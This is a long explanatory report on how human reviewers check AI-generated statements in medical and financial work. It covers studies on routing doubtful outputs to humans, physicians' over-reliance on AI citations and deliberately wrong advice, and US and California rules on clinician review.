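The AI was right on about 1,682 of all the sentences ($0.877\times1{,}918$) and 169 of the doubtful ones ($0.605\times280$), so it was right on 1,513 of the rest. People were right on about 200 of the doubtful sentences ($0.713\times280$). Putting the AI's verdicts on the confident sentences together with the human votes on the doubtful ones gives

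$$\frac{1{,}513+200}{1{,}918}\approx 89.3\%.$$

The combination therefore corrects about 30 more sentences than the AI alone. People rated only 15% of the sentences, which limited the overall gain to 1.6 percentage points but also reduced their workload.

The gain is statistically significant (p = 0.012), though probably slightly overstated. The researchers picked 0.62 because it was among the best cutoffs for these same sentences, and they had no separate set to test it on. A range of cutoffs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on the exact cutoff.

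### Nine kinds of help with the doubtful sentences

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared nine forms of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. One group saw only search results, and another saw search results with the selected quotations. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two complete AI reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

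The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 doubtful sentences. Figures marked "about" are estimated from the published averages and regression results. "No clear change" means no statistically significant difference from working without help.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
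| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations and reasoning | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower (about 53%) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower (about 45%) |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower (about 46%) |
| Two opposing reports | No clear change | No clear change |

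Showing quotations without the AI's conclusions was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but did enough harm when it was wrong that overall accuracy was only 69.8%. Showing a low confidence score did not prevent this harm, although the scores were fairly well calibrated, with higher-confidence verdicts right more often.

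People given the two opposing reports had the lowest overall accuracy, 64.9%. The reports were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and the researchers suspect that people ignored them. The model also wasn't trained to argue for both sides, so a version with that training might help more.

With nine forms of help tested, chance alone could produce a result this strong about one time in five. The finding is more believable because it matches the CSIRO comparison, where people also caught more errors with retrieved passages than with AI explanations.

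The best form of help depends on how often the AI is right. On these sentences, quotations raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and 2.5 points when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict changed it by about +14.7 and −16.5 points. If $p$ is the share of verdicts that are right, quotations alone do better when

$$8p+2.5(1-p) > 14.7p-16.5(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is below about 74%. The AI was right on 60.5% of the doubtful sentences, well below that point. On sentences with higher confidence, Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller forms of help did better than quotations. A developer who tests a tool on all statements could therefore choose the wrong display for the doubtful ones that reviewers will actually see.

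On the sentences they did rate, people were slower with each of the nine forms of help than when working alone. Bare search results slowed them the most.

Paying for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance either. In another test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided raters offered this bonus were right on 67.1% of the sentences the AI got wrong, up from 61.4% without the bonus. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus. A doctor's or analyst's sense of responsibility may therefore not be enough to stop them from accepting a convincing but wrong verdict.

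### How the combination reached 91.3%

The comparison of the nine forms of help had too few ratings per sentence for majority votes, so the researchers reran the version with search results and quotations with 264 people. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the doubtful sentences and majority votes on 84.5%, or about 237 of 280. Adding these 237 to the AI's 1,513 correct answers gives an overall accuracy of 91.2%, which matches the published 91.3% apart from rounding.

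Much of that gain comes from having several people rate each sentence. A hospital would normally have one doctor check a summary, and with one rater per sentence the same calculation gives 89.8%.

The comparison with the earlier 89.3% is also uneven. People from earlier rounds could take part again, so those given quotations may have had more practice than those who worked without help in the first round. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this could have contributed to the high score.

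### The effect of practice

A third round compared practised raters with and without help at the same time. By then, many people in the pool had done this task or similar ones for other teams. Individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% in the second round.

The quotations no longer made a significant difference. The AI's full output, including its confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The combination of AI verdicts and human majority votes still beat the AI alone, whatever help people had:

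| Help for practised raters | Accuracy of the combination |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

The researchers did not follow a fixed group of people from round to round, so unassisted scores may have improved because people who were good at the task were more likely to come back, rather than because people learned, which is the more obvious explanation. Majority votes reached 85.8% in the third round, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives both 80.6% and 84.7% for the first.

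Jain and colleagues conclude that the benefit of combining people and AI is a "moving target". They recommend adjusting the cutoff and the form of help as raters and models improve, and testing the help on the statements people will receive. They also suggest building assistants that teach raters, since help that only supplies evidence may stop being useful once people can find the evidence themselves.

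It is safer for a hospital or bank to test a tool on its own experienced staff and repeat the test after some months, because a pilot with new users could show a benefit that later disappears. The raters in this study were not specialists, and a doctor who knows the patient may perform as well as the practised raters, or better, from the first day. But doctors have to search long records, which is harder than checking facts on the web, so quotations could remain useful to them for longer than they did to people doing web checks.

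### Confident errors

By the calculation above, the AI was wrong on 236 sentences. It was confident on 125 of these, more than half, so they never reached the human raters. Even perfect raters could have raised the combined accuracy of the AI and raters to only 93.5%.

Suppose a checker performed equally well on a hospital summary with 30 statements. It would send about four to the doctor. Clinicians who labelled statements for VeriFact averaged two and a half minutes on each, so at that pace checking would take 11 minutes instead of 75 for all 30. But about two of the 26 verdicts that nobody reviewed would be wrong.

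Some of these wrong verdicts would reject correct statements, because Jain and colleagues' method accepts confident verdicts whether they approve or reject a statement. A summary tool could avoid deleting a real diagnosis by also sending the doctor every statement that the checker would reject, though wrongly accepted statements would still get through. The doctor would have more to read, but probably not much more if most statements are correct.

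Repeated votes are bad at exposing mistakes that a model makes every time. In the earlier heart valve example, a search that always found the older scan would always support "moderate", with confidence close to 1. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors by asking models each trivia or science question 15 more times. They tested a detector that measures how much the answers vary. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between runs, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that stayed the same.

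Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones. A better model may therefore make fewer errors overall, but the vote may miss a larger share of them. The models answered from memory, so the rates may differ when a model has a source to read. *HACK* (2025) also found that confident errors are common. Among hallucinations on questions whose answers the models knew, 9% to 43% were made with high certainty.

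A second model can catch some of these errors. One model kept giving the same wrong answer to some questions, and a larger model from another developer consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. But if a search gives both models the same outdated scan, they may well agree on the wrong grade.

Reviewers can also spot-check a random sample of the accepted statements. This won't find most of the errors, but it gives an estimate of how many there are. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if all 100 statements in a sample are correct, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

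Omissions still need a separate check. Sending a doctor only the doubtful statements could even make omissions harder to notice, because the doctor no longer reads the whole summary.

### Routing tests on medical text

The medical test closest to sending only doubtful statements to reviewers used the *CARE* software. Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate five times how well the source supported each summary sentence. They then used documents with known errors to set a cutoff for flagging sentences, aiming for no more than 15% of documents to contain an unsupported sentence that wasn't flagged.

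Across five types of document, the software flagged 8% to 24% of the sentences and caught 83% to 95% of those that GPT-5 had labelled unsupported. On 46 documents that clinicians had labelled, it caught 88% of the unsupported sentences. For discharge summaries, it flagged about eight sentences per document. By a rough calculation, a third of the flagged sentences were unsupported, compared with 8.5% of all sentences. Reviewers who read only the flagged sentences would therefore see errors much more often, which may help them stay alert.

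Even so, about 13% of the discharge summaries contained an unsupported sentence that the software had not flagged. A hospital could set a stricter target, but the software would then flag more sentences. The target is also an average over documents like those used to set the cutoff. A hospital with different patients or note templates would need to reset the cutoff using its own documents, and even then the average could hide a higher rate for one group of patients.

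*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) shows how much local calibration can matter. The team at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb used GPT-5-mini to decide when cancer patients had started a new line of therapy, meaning a new stage of treatment. The model interprets a patient's history but doesn't write a summary.

GPT-5-mini gave 96% of its decisions a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, so its own scores were little help in choosing what to review. The researchers instead estimated the chance of error from clinicians' earlier corrections of similar decisions:

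$$\text{estimated chance of error}=\frac{e+4\pi}{n+4}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have checked, $e$ is the number they overturned, and $\pi$ is a starting estimate based on how they usually decide such cases. Suppose clinicians counted 28% of repeated treatments as a new line, but overturned only 1 of the model's 20 decisions against a new line. The estimated chance that they would overturn the next such decision is $(1+4\times0.28)/(20+4)$, or about 9%. The starting estimate matters less as clinicians check more decisions.

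The software sends clinicians the patients whose decisions have the least support. In simulations based on 136 patients, this is how many patients clinicians had to review before no more than 5% of all patients still had an error:

| How the software chose patients | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| By the model's own confidence | 62.2% |
| By clinicians' earlier corrections | 44.6% |
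| With perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

In practice, nobody would know exactly when the 5% target had been reached. The estimate from clinicians' corrections fell to 5% after clinicians had reviewed about 56% of the patients, when the true figure was already 2.1%. The estimate from the model's own confidence reached 5% only after they had reviewed 84%. The simulations used decisions that clinicians had already made and treated all of them as correct, so they can't show whether clinicians would follow a wrong AI suggestion.

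Results were less reassuring in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), where software classified orthopaedic texts and sent 27.7% of its classifications to review. The rest were 84.4% accurate, compared with 71.5% for all cases, but they still included about 560 of the 1,425 errors. No clinicians corrected the errors sent to review, and the paper only estimates the benefit by assuming that reviewers would fix 70% of them.

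*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) earlier proposed giving clinicians the AI's guidance along with each doubtful case. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that this guidance should include evidence from the record but no verdict.

### Routing tests on financial documents

The closest tests in finance cover software that extracts values from invoices and order forms. Checking an invoice total is simpler than checking a sentence in an earnings summary, but both require deciding when to skip human review.

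Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Singapore bank OCBC, found that agreement between repeated readings was almost useless for deciding which values to send to human reviewers. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, they had two models read each document five times. When at most 10% of accepted values were allowed to be wrong, agreement between the five readings was enough to accept less than half a percent of the values. Many wrong values were the same in every reading, and if more than 10% of the unanimous values are wrong, no cutoff for agreement can keep errors within the limit.

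Voting probably worked better for Jain and colleagues because each of their 50 runs could search for different evidence, while all five readings of an invoice used the same image. Fifty votes also give a much finer scale than five.

Jin and colleagues' own software calculates its confidence in a value from several independent checks: whether the print is legible, whether the value is in the usual place on the page, whether the amounts add up, and whether a second model reads the same value. At a target error rate of 10%, it could accept 49% to 72% of the values and leave the rest to people. For real invoices, lowering the target to 5% reduced the share accepted from 49% to 28%. Even a 5% error rate would be too high for payments, since the researchers treat a single wrong account number as a critical error.

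*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026), from the Indian financial software company Perfios, reports similar results. Agreement between five readings scored 0.744 for telling right values from wrong ones, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. A combination of signals, including two differently worded requests to the model, scored 0.928. In the group with the highest confidence, 99.1% of values were right, compared with 73% overall, but the test had only 267 values.

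Kumar then applied the invoice software to shop receipts without retraining it, and the score fell to 0.858. Using labelled receipts to adjust the confidence scores reduced their average calibration error by 89%. A bank that buys such a tool should therefore expect to label some of its own documents before relying on the scores. Jin and colleagues point out that banks already check samples of processed items, including those accepted automatically, and these checks would provide new labels as documents change.

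Neither financial test involved human reviewers, who may fail to correct the doubtful values they receive. In Choi and Xie's study, junior accountants accepted suggestions that the software had marked as uncertain. A useful test for earnings summaries would be to plant errors in both the confident and the doubtful statements, have analysts check only the doubtful ones, and count the errors that remain.

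## How citations changed dermatologists' decisions

Quotations without a verdict helped Google DeepMind's raters, who were not specialists. Clinical tools such as Duke's Scout give physicians an answer and its sources together. In August 2026, researchers at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg published a test of that combination. Their system, CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), answers questions about skin diseases and cites the passages it used. Physicians got more questions right with CORA, but they often abandoned a correct answer when the sources seemed to support one of CORA's mistakes.

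### Sixteen questions, answered twice

For each question, a language model plans a search of 72 European treatment guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook. It retrieves the 50 closest passages and judges whether they contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, it rewrites the search and tries again, for up to three rounds. Another model then ranks the results, and the ten best passages go to Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, which picks an answer and lists the passages it used. The researchers chose an open model because a hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere.

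The 46 participants were licensed physicians whose work included skin conditions, with no minimum level of experience. Each of them went through 16 multiple-choice questions in the same three steps:

1. The physician answered without help.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer with up to five cited passages, and marked each passage as supporting the answer or not.
3. The physician kept the first answer or changed it.

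The invitation did not mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong, and physicians never learned whether an answer was right. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with gains at every level of experience. These are the changes behind that rise:

| First answer | Right at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| All | 608 | 128 | 736 |

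Physicians corrected about half of their initially wrong answers and abandoned 4% of their initially right ones. They made almost five corrections for every right answer they lost, which is a good ratio. However, CORA was right on about 86% of the questions in the pool that the physicians' questions came from, so a physician who copied all its answers would probably have scored higher than the group did. We can't tell from final accuracy alone whether the physicians used good judgment or copied CORA.

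### Adoption and resistance

The researchers therefore used two measures that only count decisions where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. The first is the share of right advice that physicians adopted after a wrong first answer:

$$\text{adoption}=\frac{\text{changed to the right answer}}{\text{first answer wrong, CORA right}}.$$

The second is the share of wrong advice that physicians resisted after a right first answer:

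$$\text{resistance}=\frac{\text{kept the right answer}}{\text{first answer right, CORA wrong}}.$$

Low adoption is under-reliance, and low resistance is over-reliance. A physician who always follows CORA has an adoption of 100% and a resistance of 0%, while one who always ignores it has the reverse. Both measures depended heavily on how physicians rated the sources:

| | Sources judged supportive | Sources judged unsupportive |
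|---|---|---|
| Adoption of right advice | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought the sources supported a wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 cases when they thought the sources didn't support it.

The sample is small. If we treat each decision as independent, the 95% confidence interval for resistance is roughly 19% to 55% with supportive sources and 75% to 98% without them. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because the same physician or question can appear more than once. The intervals are still far enough apart that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain.

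Bad citations also led physicians to reject right answers. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer rejected CORA's right one about two thirds of the time if its sources didn't convince them. A developer who improves the answers but not the citations may therefore lose much of the benefit.

Low resistance hardly affects overall accuracy, since physicians were right and CORA wrong in only 48 of the 736 decisions. If all 48 of CORA's wrong answers had come with sources that looked supportive, physicians would have abandoned about 31 of their own right answers instead of 17, at a resistance of 34.8%. Final accuracy would have fallen only from 82.6% to 80.7%. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would still see a gain of almost ten points over unaided physicians.

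### How a source can seem to support a wrong answer

In those 48 decisions, the physicians had just chosen the right answer, yet in 23 of them they judged that the sources supported CORA's wrong answer. The researchers point out that no source could have supported those wrong answers if the answer key was right and the sources were up to date.

The researchers' explanation is that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. Suppose a system is asked how to treat severe acne in a pregnant woman and answers "isotretinoin", citing a guideline that recommends it for severe acne. The passage is accurate and on topic, but it doesn't support the answer for this patient because the drug causes serious birth defects. Dermatologists would catch this mistake at once, but they would have more trouble if the missing detail were a rare exception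 or the order in which to try two similar drugs.

This problem can arise because of how CORA produces citations. Llama lists the passages it used, but it may have drawn the wrong conclusion from them. CORA checks whether the retrieved passages contain enough information, but it does this before Llama chooses an answer. *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) adds a check afterwards, in which a separate model tests each citation in a medical answer sentence by sentence. A tool could use such a check to hide or mark citations that match only the topic.

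The display may also have contributed. Llama highlighted sentences relevant to the question or any answer option, without access to the option CORA had chosen. This kept the highlighting neutral, but a physician in a hurry would see several highlighted sentences about the right disease and might take them as support for CORA's answer. The researchers expected all 16 questions to take 20 to 30 minutes, which leaves less than two minutes for each question and its sources. Physicians also often disagreed about whether a passage supported the answer, though they agreed more about a question's sources as a whole.

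The study may understate how persuasive sources are in practice, because the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text alone. An irrelevant passage might convince more people if it appeared under a respected guideline's name.

An earlier study from the same cancer research centre, *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a urology chatbot that shows references and previews of the source text. Thirty urologists rated UroBot much higher for verifiable sources (84% against 35%) and correct recommendations (73% against 50%), and they trusted it more. It is reasonable to trust a more accurate tool more, but physicians in the CORA study seem to have also trusted wrong answers that came with plausible sources.

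### Did the citations cause the change?

The CORA study doesn't prove that supportive-looking citations made physicians change their minds, because the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and their ratings may partly reflect what they already believed. A physician who is certain that CORA is wrong will look for flaws in its sources. One who is half guessing may find the same sources convincing and also be more willing to switch. In both cases, the physician's confidence in their first answer would explain both the rating and the decision.

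The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so we don't know whether citations made physicians more or less vulnerable to wrong answers overall. Citations may have exposed some errors and disguised others.

It is also unclear whether CORA caused the whole rise in accuracy. Physicians saw every question twice, and some might have noticed a detail they had misread the first time without any help. Others might have done just as well with an ordinary search of the guidelines. Separating these effects would require one group that answers twice without help and another that gets the guidelines and a search box.

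The two-step design does prevent the common mistake of assuming that anyone who repeats the AI's error must have copied it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), but physicians also gave it in 19 of 47 (40%) when the AI's suggestion was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant, and some cases mislead both people and software. In the CORA study, resistance includes only physicians who started with the right answer, so shared mistakes can't lower it.

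The study's participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, which may have made them more likely to defend their own. Many users of such tools see the AI's answer straight away, so resistance at work could be lower than in the study.

### Physicians given deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can answer more of the causal question by planting the errors themselves. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They could use their usual resources and also consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the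 six recommendations.

The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the adjusted difference in reasoning scores on the other three was about 28 points. Besides the diagnosis itself, the reasoning score included points for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis and for proposing sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025).

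The trial is good evidence that the quality of advice matters even to trained physicians who can ignore it. It is weaker evidence that wrong advice made them worse than they would have been alone, because the comparison group saw ChatGPT's unaltered advice for the same cases. Part of the 14-point difference may be the benefit the comparison group got from good advice. A group with no AI would have shown how much of the difference was harm from wrong advice.

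A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, this group saw a red, amber or green light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. The group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

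That is encouraging for tools that flag doubtful statements, and it contrasts with Google DeepMind's study, where confidence scores didn't prevent over-reliance. But the lights may be less reliable at work than they were in the trial, because the researchers planted the errors and the three other models had no particular reason to share them. Models do share some natural errors, and a green light on one of those could make a physician less careful. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it can't show which of them helped.

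Experience made a large difference in a smaller experiment by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a sentence interpreting it. Every resident saw some accurate estimates and some deliberately wrong ones, and recommended what to do next. The table shows how often the recommendation was right:

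| Residents and cases | Accurate estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage, cancers | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced, cancers | 88.0% | 96.0% |

Each cell in the cancer rows covers about 25 decisions, so the apparent improvement among advanced residents is probably due to chance. The wrong estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points. An advanced resident can dismiss a 10% risk estimate for an obvious cancer but might miss a subtler error.

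Other results on experience are mostly similar. Columbia DBMI reports that medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced doctors did. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading AI explanations made 111 novice medical students significantly less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement. Hospitals often have junior doctors write the first draft of a discharge summary, so AI text may most easily mislead the people who check it most closely.

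Experience may not help physicians much when they have to learn from a tool's results that it is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with a new drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after every decision.

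The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. Their own choices helped hide the error, because at those treatment rates about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover and only 14 of the others. That difference seems to confirm the labels unless the physician separates treated from untreated patients. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice that too. A hospital therefore can't count on its doctors to discover what a checking tool misses through daily use of it.

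### From medical questions to summaries

All of these experiments asked physicians for a medical judgment, so they could use their training to test the advice. A reviewer often can't test a statement in a summary this way. For example, a doctor can't work out from medical knowledge what dose a patient took in March. A doctor who treated the patient may remember, but one who has just met the patient has no initial answer to defend, and may accept a plausible link even more readily than the physicians in the CORA study did.

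In other ways, the reviewer's task is easier. A physician using a guideline has to work out whether its general advice applies to a particular patient, while a reviewer only has to check whether each statement in the summary matches that patient's record. The problem from the CORA study returns when a link leads to a passage that is on topic but doesn't show whether the statement is correct, as with the older scan in the heart valve example.

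Reviewers of summaries may also check less than the physicians in the CORA study, who had to rate every source before they could continue. Many of those physicians still accepted wrong answers, and a reviewer with 30 statements to check and patients waiting can skip the links. CORA's answers were wrong about one time in seven, whereas errors in summaries are rarer, and the CORA study had no equivalent of an omission from a summary.

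The researchers propose pairing right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that only match the topic, sources that contradict them, and no sources at all. The same experiment would work for summaries. In the heart valve example, some reviewers would see the correct "severe" and others the incorrect "moderate", each with the cardiologist's note, the older scan or no link, assigned at random. If reviewers accepted "moderate" more often with the older scan than with no link, the link would have caused the extra errors.

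## Rules that rely on human review

Most rules for AI in medicine and finance require less of the reviewer than the CORA study required of its physicians. The rules require that a professional be able to review the AI's output, or have reviewed it, but rarely specify what the review involves.

### The US test for decision-support software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software alone can be a device. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law, excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

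1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them to make a decision about a patient.

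The conditions apply to what the developer intends the software to do. To meet the condition on independent review, the developer must give professionals the means to check a recommendation, but nobody has to show that professionals actually check it. Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it remains a device under FDA oversight.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the test. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and makes a small correction to one issued on 6 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) contains a transcript. The guidance is not binding, and developers can enable independent review in other ways, but the FDA recommends that they:

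- state the software's purpose and its intended users and patients
- identify the medical information it needs and how good that information has to be
- describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm
- show the patient's own information alongside each recommendation, including any missing or unexpected data

The FDA also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant information first. Evidence links suit this advice because they let a doctor open the cardiologist's note without searching the record. The advice on missing data could also expose some omissions, such as when a tool warns that it failed to open a letter from a kidney specialist. This kind of warning would not help if the tool read the letter but left out its main point.

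### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA warns in the guidance that automation bias can lead a professional to follow wrong advice, or to miss a necessary step because the software did not prompt it. It says urgency makes this worse because the user has too little time to consider other information. In its view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, such as a sepsis or stroke alarm, therefore can't meet the condition on independent review, however well its output is explained.

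According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, though its examples give some idea. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules for certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it will oversee the same software if the prediction covers the next 24 hours.

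The FDA's limit covers only urgent decisions, so it doesn't seem to include ordinary time pressure. But the FDA's reasoning would also apply to many routine appointments. A family doctor may need most of an appointment just to read the record, which leaves little time for independent review even if the decision could wait a week.

### Is a record summary a medical device?

A plain summary of a patient's record is probably not a device under the US test. The FDA lists patient data reports and summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can fall outside the definition if they meet the other conditions. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* also concludes that software summarizing patient data may be exempt.

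The guidance leaves some doubt about current summary tools because its detailed examples are simpler. One example recommends assessments before discharge, such as a pain assessment, and another gathers care instructions to help a professional prepare discharge papers. Neither turns hundreds of notes into a narrative. Covington also lists AI among the subjects the guidance doesn't address.

Whether software counts as a device can depend on its input and purpose. Software that summarizes a cardiologist's written report of a heart scan works with medical information, but software that measures the valve in the scan itself analyses a medical image, so it is a device. A tool that reads a radiologist's report of a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a specific drug is also a device, because it gives a time-critical directive.

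If a summary tool falls outside the definition, hospitals can use it without the FDA first examining its error rate or how well doctors check its summaries, so the hospitals' own testing matters more.

### California: no notice if a professional has reviewed the message

California's AB 3030, a 2024 law, gives clinics a direct reason to have someone read AI-written messages. When a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, the message must disclose this and explain how to contact a person. Letters and emails need the notice at the beginning, and online chats must display it throughout. Messages about appointments or bills don't need the notice.

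The notice is also unnecessary if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message, according to the text in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024)*. The Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill, lists this exemption among the changes legislators made while the bill was under discussion.

The law does not define "reviewed", set a minimum review time, mention checking the patient's record, or require the provider to document the review. In the simulation with 20 primary care physicians, most missed each planted error. If those messages had been real, a physician's reading would have been enough to remove the notice, and the patients would have received the wrong advice with no sign that AI had written it. LexBlog reports concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and urges providers to make sure that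 review does not become automatic approval.

AB 3030 covers only messages to patients. It would apply to discharge instructions that AI writes for the patient but not to a discharge summary for the next doctor.

A newer California law, AB 1979, is more relevant to clinical summaries. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect in January 2027. It requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI decision support informs care, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026).

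The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that an April version of the bill would have required hospitals and clinics to ensure that a professional actually exercised independent judgment when approving a decision based on AI output. That version also counted communication about handing over a patient as a clinical decision, which would probably have included many discharge summaries. The final law protects only the ability to use judgment, and it exempts documentation that doesn't involve professional judgment. It is debatable whether a discharge summary qualifies for this exemption, because copying a medication list may need no judgment, but deciding which diagnoses the next doctor must know about surely does.

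### AI scribes: a duty to check, but few instructions

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents in English that affect how clinicians use these tools. Thirteen deal directly with scribes or AI-written clinical notes, and the rest cover related subjects such as privacy, medical devices and professional conduct.

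In the 13 direct documents, checking by the clinician is the central safeguard, but the documents describe it differently. These are some examples from the direct documents and from professional guidance:

| Issuer | What it expects |
|---|---|
| Australasian Institute of Digital Health | The clinician confirms that the information is "true, accurate, and complete" |
| Ontario's privacy commissioner | Someone reviews the note for accuracy before it enters the record, and the software flags unreviewed text and blocks its disclosure |
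| Manitoba's medical regulator | The clinician must "verify and validate" the text |
| Royal Devon, an English hospital trust | A leaflet promises patients that clinicians will always review the notes |

These differences could change what a reviewer does. Taken literally, a requirement to check accuracy could let a reviewer approve a note that leaves out an allergy, but a requirement to check completeness could not. Atiku points out that the standards don't specify what reviewers should compare the note with, such as the clinician's memory, the transcript or the audio recording. Few of the direct documents indicate how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should make time for it.

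Some rules describe the errors to look for. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns of invented diagnoses and of confusing "medication" with "mediation". A Welsh health board warns that "does" can become "does not". Testers in south-west England found errors in the summaries from every product they tried, and accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software. A clinician who has learned one version's typical mistakes may therefore look for the wrong ones a few months later.

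Atiku calls the shared approach a "drafting fiction", in which the text counts as a draft until a clinician's approval makes it a professional record. The term does not imply deception, and doctors have long corrected dictated drafts. But Atiku is concerned that errors in AI drafts are harder to see because the text is fluent and plausible, and that the guidance doesn't provide for the extra work of finding them.

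The analysis is limited because the search ended in May 2026 and Atiku coded all the documents alone. It also left out advice from membership bodies such as the British Medical Association, which may be more practical. But the missing details are a problem even if other bodies supply them, because a clinic that follows only the official documents won't see them.

Reviewing a scribe's note should be easier than reviewing a summary of a long record, because the clinician took part in the conversation. So guidance that is vague about scribes helps even less when a doctor is checking a summary of a hospital stay.

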